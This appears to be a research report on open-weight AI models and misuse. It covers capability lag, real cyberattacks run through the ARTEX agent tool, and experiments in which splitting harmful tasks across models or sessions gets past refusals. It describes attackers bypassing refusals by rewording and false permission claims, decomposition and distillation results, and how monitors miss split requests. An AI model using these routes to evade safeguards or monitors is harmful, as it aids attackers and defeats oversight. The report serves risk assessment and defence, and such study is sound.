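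Moonshot achieved this improvement with the same base model it used for Kimi K3. The new model differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI did much the same with GLM-5.3, which shares its base with GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Developers can evidently raise a model's cyber ability sharply within a few months, so a reassuring test result can go out of date just as quickly.

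### Attacks on real software

GLM-5.3 can also attack programs that people use every day. Epoch AI tested it on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. The model turned them into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). That excludes preparation, and Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research in total. It spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, but doesn't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models.

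Other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable but uneven. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse.

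### Biology

The evidence on biology is much more limited. None of the estimates above gives a separate lag for biology, and CAISI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered rather than how accurate its answers were.

The cyber estimates can't fill this gap, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. The lag varies between fields even for harmless skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture, compared with four months in general ability. Biology is also harder to test than cyber ability. A simulated network shows at once whether an attack worked, but checking a model's laboratory advice requires someone to try it or an expert to judge it. Even a precise measurement of the lag on written questions would therefore be weak evidence about biological weapons.

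### What it takes to run these models

The best open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary computer. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Maier. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights would take up about 350 gigabytes and Kimi K3's about 1.4 terabytes. A good consumer graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights Z.AI has also published, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would still need about 160 gigabytes at the same compression.

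People who can't afford the hardware can still use these models through a hosting company, which runs them and charges by the token. Epoch AI ran its Firefox tests this way. Someone who wants to avoid a host's monitoring can rent machines and load the weights onto them, which takes more skill but costs much less than buying the hardware.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. If that holds for cyber capabilities, a home computer could run a model as capable as Mythos 5 by about mid-2027. It may take longer, because Epoch measured general performance, and small models may fall further behind on attacks that require hours of planning.

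### A steady lag and a rising level

All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders have been able to test. AI companies also have stronger models that they have not released or have given only to selected partners. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI therefore thinks the true lag may be longer than four months. A longer lag matters little for judging what attackers can get, because it means the ability existed earlier, not that people can download it later. It matters more to defenders who get early access to unreleased models, because they have longer to prepare.

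The lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the models are. If open-weight models stay five months behind closed models, they improve just as fast. In June 2026 the best open-weight model stalled a third of the way through an undefended network. By November people could download one that sometimes broke into a network with standard protections, though AISI's estimate of the lag had hardly changed.

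Closed frontier models have meanwhile improved. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, according to Mantell and Stewart. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 for general ability in November. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's closed frontier during 2027, according to Faisal. Anyone could then download a model that can break into a network like "Zero Energy", where a security review had found no way in.

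## Do attackers use unprotected models in practice?

Attackers use open-weight models in real cyberattacks, and the public evidence became much stronger in autumn 2026. In the best-documented case, the attacker probably accessed the main model through an online reseller. There is little evidence of how many attackers run altered models on their own machines. In early 2026, even criminals who wanted an unrestricted model often got more done with a closed one.

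### What each observer can see

Every source of evidence covers only part of the misuse.

| Observer | Sees | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a closed model | Requests and accounts on its own service | Other companies' models, and anything people run privately |
| Security firm investigating attacks | Traces on victims' networks, and servers that attackers leave open | Often, which model the attacker used, or whether there was one |
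| Firm monitoring criminal forums | Questions, adverts and boasts | People who don't post, and whether the claims are true |
| Firm scanning the internet | Attack software on machines it can reach | Software behind firewalls, and the purpose of each installation |
| Government agency | Victims' reports, firms' findings and classified intelligence | Attacks that nobody notices or reports |

A provider can learn only part of how attackers use AI from the accounts it bans. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI to write malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already broken into.

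These figures count only the accounts that Anthropic caught, so they would rise if Anthropic got better at catching people, even if misuse stayed the same. They also don't measure how many attackers chose another model. Mishcon de Reya warns that the most capable attackers may use open-weight models or other providers to avoid being watched, so the data probably understates what they do.

Security firms can sometimes recover an attacker's conversations with a model. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs left on users' computers by programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model write and run software there. Most of the programs Talos names are built around closed models, so the collection contains few people who used only a local model and can't be used to estimate how common they are.

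Many of the detailed cases are also known because an attacker was careless. One left his files on a server he had broken into, and others exposed their working folders to the internet. This evidence misses careful attackers, whichever models they use, and someone careful enough to avoid a provider's monitoring is probably also careful with servers.

### Why criminals stayed with closed models

At the start of 2026, people on criminal forums wanted to run their own models but had little success. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes users of every skill level trying models on their own hardware to avoid refusals, bans and monitoring. Some installed old models that others had altered to refuse nothing. They discussed costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and training times of 3 to 12 months, and admitted that the models made a lot up. A seller of offensive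 hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

Check Point Research also cites a comparison published with RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool that uses AI to find and exploit software flaws. Commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google consistently produced attack code that compiled, at about three cents per flaw. The tool's developers marked locally run models as "often broken" and unreliable for the same job. The local models often failed to produce code that compiled, which is a low standard because such code may still not work.

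The most impressive criminal software in the digest was also made with a commercial product. A single developer used a paid AI programming tool from ByteDance to write VoidLink, a set of programs for controlling hacked Linux machines. The plan called for three teams to work for 30 weeks, but the developer had over 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Check Point Research first thought a team had written it, and learned how it was made only because the developer exposed the planning documents by mistake.

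The forum evidence is qualitative and doesn't include a count of how many people ran local models. Check Point Research's digest is good evidence that ordinary forum users found local models disappointing in early 2026. It is weak evidence about more capable attackers, who, as Check Point Research acknowledges, leave far fewer traces on open forums.

A case from June shows how much a person could do with closed models. OALABS Research, a malware analysis group, obtained the working files of a hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes him as not very skilled. He often gave the models vague instructions and let them work out the details, and he edited his own CV on the server he was attacking from. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage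 policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got past all of them by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission.

Cisco Talos found much the same across its logs, where a simple, unverified claim of permission was usually enough to get a model to comply. Sometimes a model refused and requested proof that the system's owner had agreed to a test, but the wording of a request alone doesn't show whether the user has permission.

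Even some products that criminals buy as unrestricted models run on closed models. The sellers of Xanthorox, a service sold on illicit marketplaces, claimed that it was an independent model. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Hultquist, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts found it relied on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. This is only one service, and Google would be more likely to notice one that used commercial models than one that ran privately. Still, it shows that adverts for "uncensored" models are poor evidence that criminals are using such models.

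### What the preference says about refusals

An attacker who stays with a closed model accepts some refusals and the risk of a ban in return for better work. A simple way to compare models is by what a finished task costs:

cost of a finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of dealing with refusals and bans) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

Refusals barely hindered the hacker in the OALABS case. The models flagged fewer than 1% of his sessions and he only had to reword a few requests, so an unprotected model would have saved him very little. If it had also succeeded half as often, switching would have been worthwhile only if each attempt cost less than half as much. The formula leaves out the risk that failed attempts alert the victim, so it favours weak models.

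So attackers' choice of closed models in early 2026 shows that the refusals they met were easy to get round, not that they cared little about refusals in general. Attackers will have more reason to use unprotected models if providers make refusals harder to get round, for instance with filters like those on Claude Fable 5, or if open-weight models become cheaper or more reliable.

Cisco Talos concluded that what attackers achieve with AI depends largely on their existing skill, because novices can't fix or extend the software a model gives them. The hacker with 14 victims, an apparent counterexample, was using two of the best models of the time. Unskilled attackers may need a capable model more than experts do, because experts can correct a weaker model's mistakes. That would help explain why ordinary forum users gave up on local models.

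Uren argued in June that this hacker could by then have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine. His opinion is informed, but nobody has tested it by repeating the 14 attacks with Qwen. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported similar views from researchers, who thought restricted access, high costs and a lack of incentive to change methods were all becoming weaker barriers.

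### The claim that criminals have gone private

The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, describes criminals who no longer need to ask for help on forums because they can run ready-made or altered models on their own machines. Flashpoint warns that defenders can't see what happens on those machines. The company collected over 22 million posts from the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes.

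The 22 million figure is a count of posts, including adverts that sellers post repeatedly, and it doesn't separate local models from closed ones. The move to private machines is Flashpoint's interpretation. If criminals had stopped asking technical questions on forums, they might have moved to private machines, but they might also have found closed models easier to use. Flashpoint groups custom-built criminal models with ways of getting round commercial models' safeguards, so its account doesn't show how much of the activity involves models without safeguards. The company also recommends monitoring hidden criminal forums, a service it sells.

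Flashpoint and Check Point disagree about how widely criminals use local models. Check Point found that use was growing but limited in January and February, while Flashpoint covered January to June. Use may have changed quickly in the spring, when better open-weight models came out, or the two firms may have been watching different people. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what share of criminals use local models, and neither firm published a figure.

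### The autumn attacks

Stronger evidence came from attacks with ARTEX, a program that a Chinese developer published in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it directs several AI agents to carry it out. It contains no model, so the user connects one. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states have used ARTEX. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

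The first well-documented campaign hit South Korean banks. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to late September and early October, and the FBI later said that about 67,000 people had their personal information stolen. The security company CrowdStrike reports in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that it found the attacker's servers. Files on them showed that the AI-driven tool ARTEX had run mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model.

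The attacker probably reached that model through a reseller, a business that passes customers' requests on to AI models, rather than running it himself. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) attributes this view to CrowdStrike. The reseller could in principle have kept records or cut him off. If it forwarded his requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek received them too, but perhaps mixed in with other customers' requests.

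In late October CrowdStrike reported a second, much broader campaign, in which a group it links to China and calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says that a single control server attacked targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days, and that the group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. The server occasionally exposed transcripts of the agents' work, which CrowdStrike recovered and which are direct evidence of how the group used AI. But no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings, and most of the 200 organisations were targets that the group may not have breached.

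The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) stated that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The agency said this was because the models were capable enough, were fairly cheap, and showed no noticeable guardrails when the user presented the work as security testing.

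This is the closest thing to a public comparison of the models attackers choose, but the FBI gave no numbers. It covers one attack program, made by a Chinese developer. Some of the known users also appear to be Chinese, so they may have chosen models that were familiar and easy to get. Users of other attack programs may choose differently.

Outside firms have counted ARTEX installations but haven't broken the counts down by model. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines running exposed copies in early November. The FBI cited a figure of over 1,600. These counts show that the program spread quickly, but some of the copies may belong to legitimate testers, and a scan doesn't reveal how many attacks each one carried out.

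Attackers who wanted the most capable open-weight model would have chosen GLM-5.3 or one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Choosing DeepSeek's Flash models instead makes sense for someone testing hundreds of targets for well-known weaknesses, because each extra attempt costs money and a better model finds only a little more. Cheap open-weight models had apparently become good enough for this kind of attack.

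### What the official warnings add

On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attacks' speed and low cost to attack programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

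The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resellers, which can offer closed models too. Nor did it say how many of those with open-weight models ran them privately. As an official judgement, the statement deserves more weight than a vendor's because the NCSC's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. But outsiders can't check classified evidence, and neither of the news reports on the statement gives a figure for the rise.

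The NCSC also stressed that the attackers used known weaknesses and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs are also noisy on a network, so anyone looking for them can easily detect them, though future ones may be quieter. The attacks had changed in speed, persistence and price.

CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and its analyst Eric Loui said that older models with weak safeguards worked well enough for many of them. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one of Loui's cases, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and about 90 minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw. If older models can do this, the models themselves may not have been the main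 cause of the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Before the summer, attackers probably lacked software that could direct a model through a whole attack, and that software is now as easy to copy as model weights.

On 5 December the FBI broadened its warning beyond ARTEX. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift, and dates AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure back to at least October. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The warning is mainly a guide to recognising the attacks, and is stronger evidence that attackers use AI agents than that they need unprotected models to do so.

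### One attacker, several models

Several of these attackers used more than one model. The hacker in the OALABS case used two closed models from competing companies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions another commercial model alongside DeepSeek. In the South Korean attacks, the attacker used DeepSeek for most of the automated work, and GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for extra sessions in Claude Code.

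AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) names Claude Code as one of the attacker's tools. Claude Code can run with other companies' models, and in at least some sessions it did, so readers could easily conclude from the report, wrongly, that Anthropic's models did the work. Anthropic would not normally receive the requests from those sessions, so even a perfect monitor on its side would have missed them.

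Cisco Talos found a clearer example of an attacker changing models because of a refusal. The attacker, a Spanish speaker, was looking for flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. The first model refused to help. He spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case his agent copied an application's database, with records of over 1,300 users. The refusal delayed him but didn't stop him, which is the concern about unprotected models. This is only one case, though, and the attacks were on small applications, which an uncensored model could evidently handle.

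None of these cases shows an attacker dividing a task among companies so that each would see only a harmless part. People use several models for ordinary reasons, such as price, convenience, a ban on one account or the hope of a better answer. In the South Korean case, the attacker gave DeepSeek most of the attack, which suggests they weren't trying to spread it thinly. Cisco Talos did find people splitting work into innocent-looking pieces, including the makers of a toolkit called Hephaestus, which spreads a campaign over more than a dozen agents. Those agents have different roles, but they may all have run on one company's models.

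Still, when an attacker uses several providers, each provider sees only part of the activity, whether or not the attacker intended this. In the South Korean case, xAI could have examined the Grok sessions without learning how the same person was using DeepSeek.

### Why none of this carries over to biology

All of this evidence concerns cyberattacks and online fraud. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts for cyber misuse, and the firms that watch networks and forums would have little chance of noticing someone who asked a private model about a pathogen. The lack of documented cases therefore doesn't show whether anyone has used an unprotected model for biological or chemical weapons.

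Even a precise figure for the share of hackers who use open-weight models would be almost no help in predicting what people trying to make a biological weapon would do. Cybercrime is profitable, and large numbers of people attempt it every day, whereas very few people try to make a biological weapon.

Attackers' preference for closed models may not carry over to biology either, and it is unclear whether it would be stronger or weaker there. The most cautious closed models refuse almost all hazardous biology questions, so a model without refusals would be more useful to someone seeking to cause biological harm than it is to a hacker. But reliability would also matter more, since someone following bad laboratory advice may lose weeks before noticing. Nobody has published observations of real attempts that would show which effect is larger.

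## Can models that are each safe enable harm together?

They can, at least in tests with written questions and simulated computer systems. A person can get the harmless-looking parts of a task from a protected model and leave the rest to an unprotected one, which researchers call decomposition. Decomposition helps most when the unprotected model is weak, and downloadable models are now much stronger than the one used in the main experiment.

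### Ability and willingness

A model can help someone cause harm only if it can do the task and doesn't refuse. Developers can therefore judge a model safe either because it refuses harmful tasks or because it isn't capable enough to do them.

Suppose a harmful task has one part that is hard but looks harmless, and other parts that are easy but plainly harmful. A strong protected model could do every part but refuses when it sees the whole task. A weak unprotected model refuses nothing but can't do the hard part. Neither model completes the task when tested alone, but someone could complete it by getting the hard part from the strong model and the rest from the weak one, without the strong model breaking any of its rules. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025; first released in 2024) found that such combinations succeeded at harmful tasks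 much more often than either model did alone.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that if a forbidden goal requires two abilities and each of two systems has a different one, the systems can reach the goal together but not alone. The proof is deliberately simple, and Spera acknowledges that computer security researchers have studied the problem for decades. Spera also has a patent filing on a related way of checking combined systems. In 900 records of AI systems using several tools on ordinary tasks, Spera found that about 43% included a step that needed more than one ability at once. Such steps are evidently common, but this doesn't show how often they lead to harm.

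*Runaway Reaction* (2026), which deals with the skills people add to AI agents, shows that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it must be safe too, because the combination can do everything its parts can. The reverse doesn't hold, because the combination can also do more. The paper counts four arrangements for a skill with two abilities: either ability alone, or both in either order. Two such skills with no ability in common allow 64 arrangements together, and 56 of those exist in neither skill alone. Most of those 56 may be useless or harmless, but someone who checks the skills separately will never see them.

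### A test that needs both models

These proofs show that combined harm is possible, but only experiments can show how much a combination helps an attacker. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most informative one so far, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which measures both how much help an attacker gets and how likely they are to be caught. A stateful defence judges a request together with the user's earlier requests.

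The researchers needed questions that were too hard for the weak model, because otherwise an attacker could use it alone. The strong model had to refuse the questions, or the attacker could just ask it. But a strong model also had to be capable of answering them, since no combination could succeed otherwise. Existing tests often failed the refusal requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge.

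Brown and colleagues used an AI model to write thousands of multiple-choice questions and kept about 1% of them, which left 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. They treated an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Still, the biology questions seem to measure real knowledge. Ten models ranked in nearly the same order on them as on established biology tests, with a correlation of 0.94. WMDP's biology questions had a correlation of only 0.11 with those tests.

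The researchers then measured uplift, which is how much the strong model raises the attacker's chance of success:

uplift = share of questions the combination answers correctly − share the weak model answers correctly alone

The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024 that did little better than guessing. It split each question into parts and assembled the final answer, while the protected model received only the parts. For comparison, the researchers also asked each protected model the questions directly and tried four kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly.

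| Protected model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Combined with the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but the combination that included it still answered about half the questions. The real uplift from GPT-5 was roughly 25 points, since random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%. The 49-point gap between the combination and asking GPT-5 directly overstates the attacker's gain, because the direct score counts refusals as wrong answers and so falls below chance. Combining helped least with o3-mini, which answered most questions when asked directly.

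The parts often looked suspicious too. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, and combinations did better with models that answered more of the parts. A provider could therefore reduce the uplift by training its model to refuse more of these questions, but honest users ask similar ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring how much forbidden information a set of answers reveals in total, and proved that limiting this leakage also makes a model less useful to honest users.

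The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them. That result is also less certain because there were only 15 questions. The benchmark shows that knowledge can be obtained in pieces despite refusals, but like other multiple-choice tests, it doesn't show whether people can use that knowledge to cause harm.

### How visible the parts are

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a filter could recognise the parts of split questions. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts. After they trained it on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the parts.

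They then had the monitor store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and evaluate them together. This raised the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the trained filter's score only from 0.76 to 0.79.

Even with memory, the monitor raised mostly false alarms. When one request in a hundred was harmful and the monitor was set to catch 90% of the misuse, about 13% of its alarms were correct, compared with 1.5% for a monitor that judged each request on its own. The harmless requests came from WMDP, so they were about sensitive subjects too and may have been harder to distinguish from attacks than everyday traffic. But the test favoured the defender in one respect, because one provider received all the parts and could link them to one user.

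### Newer models

The newest protected model in these experiments was GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, CAISI had found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 performed about as well. Someone with an altered copy of DeepSeek V4 would have little reason to combine GPT-5 with a small model from 2024. They might still want help from a newer closed model, but the gap between that model and DeepSeek V4 would be much narrower than the gap between GPT-5 and the small model in the experiment.

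Splitting a harmful task into parts still gets past the refusals of newer models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven models as agents on 253 harmful tasks in simulated workplace software. Six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When given the same tasks in parts, these six refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of tasks. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%.

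One agent did every part of each task with no memory of the earlier parts, so this experiment measured the effect of splitting tasks, not of combining two models. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes rather than refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their smaller counterparts, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, even though more capable models might be expected to make fewer mistakes. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to overthinking.

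A small altered Llama model refused none of the whole tasks but completed none, which shows that removing refusals isn't enough if a model lacks ability. But the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that were too hard for such a model. The experiment didn't include an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which would be far more capable and could attempt the tasks without splitting them.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, came closer to testing a combination. An altered 14-billion-parameter model split 600 harmful goals into parts, eight other models took turns answering the parts, and the altered model assembled the answers. Four AI judges compared the assembled results and chose the more useful one. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to contribute more. However, nobody tried to carry out the written answers.

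Partial refusals did not reliably prevent this. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the parts outright and another 19.2% partially, but its assembled results compared well with those of the other models. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11.1% outright and did comparatively badly, perhaps because an outright refusal leaves nothing to assemble.

Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why better models might contribute more. Training pushes a model's answers towards the pattern of answers in its training data. Let R be the chance that the model's answers to k parts combine into something forbidden, and let R* be the same chance if the answers followed that pattern exactly. If the average gap between the model's answers and the pattern is Δ, then:

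|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

With five parts and a Δ of 0.01, R and R* can differ by at most about 16 percentage points. As Δ shrinks, R must move closer to R*. Better training creates no risk of this kind if the data lacks the ingredients for a harmful result, because R* is then zero. But if the data contains those ingredients, even in scattered pieces, a better model will come closer to supplying them.

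The formula is of little use for estimating the size of the risk in real models. With five parts, the limit reaches 100 percentage points once Δ reaches 0.4, and then it rules nothing out. Δ adds up the differences over a whole answer, so it will probably exceed 0.4 for long answers. The comparisons between models are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

### Passing ability on through training

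A protected model can also help an unprotected one more slowly, through distillation, in which a developer trains the second model on the first one's answers. The developer doesn't need the first model's weights. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

A model trained on another model's answers may learn to imitate them without gaining all the ability behind them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Fable, may be an example. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi considers it "somewhat distilled" and thinks its benchmark scores probably overstate how well it works in practice. Neither the allegation nor thezvi's impression shows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from another model.

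*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which training an open-weight model on harmless-looking answers from a protected model closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. If the open-weight model had scored 20 and the frontier model 70, for example, the trained model would have scored 40. The researchers relied mainly on an AI system to grade the models' written instructions. It agreed with human experts' preferences 88% of the time, but missed about half of the errors the researchers had planted. The 40% is therefore a rough estimate of how much the written instructions improved, and doesn't show whether anyone could follow them successfully.

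Training on openly harmful answers worked better than training on the protected model's answers, so the guardrails did limit what the open-weight model learned. But the open-weight model keeps what it has learned, whereas decomposition requires the protected model's help with each new task. The provider can interfere only while someone is collecting the answers, because banning the account afterwards does not stop the trained model from working.

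### When combining adds little

Combining models fails if the hard part of the task is itself plainly harmful. In the example with parts A, B and C, the strong model will refuse B if it is openly a request for the dangerous step, just as it refuses the whole task. Biology probably has more such steps than cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same technical help. The most cautious closed models also refuse many borderline biology questions, which leaves fewer useful parts they will help with.

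An attacker can try to make a subtask look innocent by leaving out its purpose, but the model may need that information to do the subtask well. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in accuracy on harmless maths problems. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, solved 79.5% of the problems in one go. When the researchers split the work into four stages and showed the model the original problem at each stage, it solved 55.5%. When each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, it solved 15.0%. In a separate check, showing the later stages half of the problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

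The newer Gemma 4 12B also lost 37 points when it couldn't see the original problem. But the loss varied a lot between models, and in some cases clearer instructions removed most of it. All 21 models in the study were small, so frontier models may lose less. An attacker can also see the whole task while assembling the answers, unlike the later stages in this experiment. The figures show that missing context can hurt performance, but not how much an attacker would lose.

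Splitting a task also creates more chances for error. If a task needs six parts and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is only 53%. A weak model may not notice that an answer from the strong one is wrong, since it couldn't have worked out the answer itself. This calculation doesn't fit every task, though. Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of parts and the success rate, perhaps because tasks with more parts had easier ones. On written questions, the parts may also give overlapping clues, so one wrong answer need not ruin the result. Still, accuracy fell when Brown and colleagues split questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly, so splitting is worthwhile only as a way to get round refusals.

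The gain also shrinks as the unprotected model gets better. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with much stronger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions correctly alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, though help from Gemini 2.5 raised its score to 85%. Qwen3 was among the models used to set the answer key, which may have favoured it. Llama 3.1 405B gained more, rising from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but it had refused some of the questions. A copy altered to stop refusing would probably have scored higher alone and gained less from GPT-5.

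Combining models is most useful for any given task after a closed model can do the hard part and before an open-weight model can do the whole task. If the hard part is the only obstacle, that period is about as long as the capability lag of four to eight months. It lasts longer for people who can run only small models. Brown and colleagues point out that a closed service can still help someone who has an equally good model, because it may run much faster or have better tools. New closed models also keep making harder tasks possible, so combining will help with some tasks as long as open-weight models trail. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, so the length of the period there is unknown.

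## Does spreading a task across models defeat each provider's monitor?

Spreading a task across models defeats each provider's monitor for the parts that look harmless. If a person sends each of these parts to a different company, each company receives a request that innocent customers also make, and cannot tell from its records where the answer will go. A monitor can still catch any part that is harmful by itself. Spreading a task over several accounts at one company has much the same effect, and most of the research is about that case.

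### What each monitor misses

How much a monitor can notice depends on how many of a person's requests it covers.

| What the monitor covers | What it misses |
|---|---|
| One message | Everything the person asked before or will ask next |
| One conversation | The person's other conversations |
| One account | The person's other accounts, and whether several people share this one |
| All accounts at one provider | Which accounts belong to the same person, and who combines the answers |
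| One provider's share of a task spread over several | Every request sent to the other providers |
| Nothing, because the model runs on the user's own machine | Everything |

A single message often fits an innocent purpose as well as a harmful one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the examples of translating a text, modifying code and creating a website. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging messages in isolation. Its models refused openly malicious requests from the hackers it caught, and the hackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead. They probably assembled the pieces elsewhere, but OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its service.

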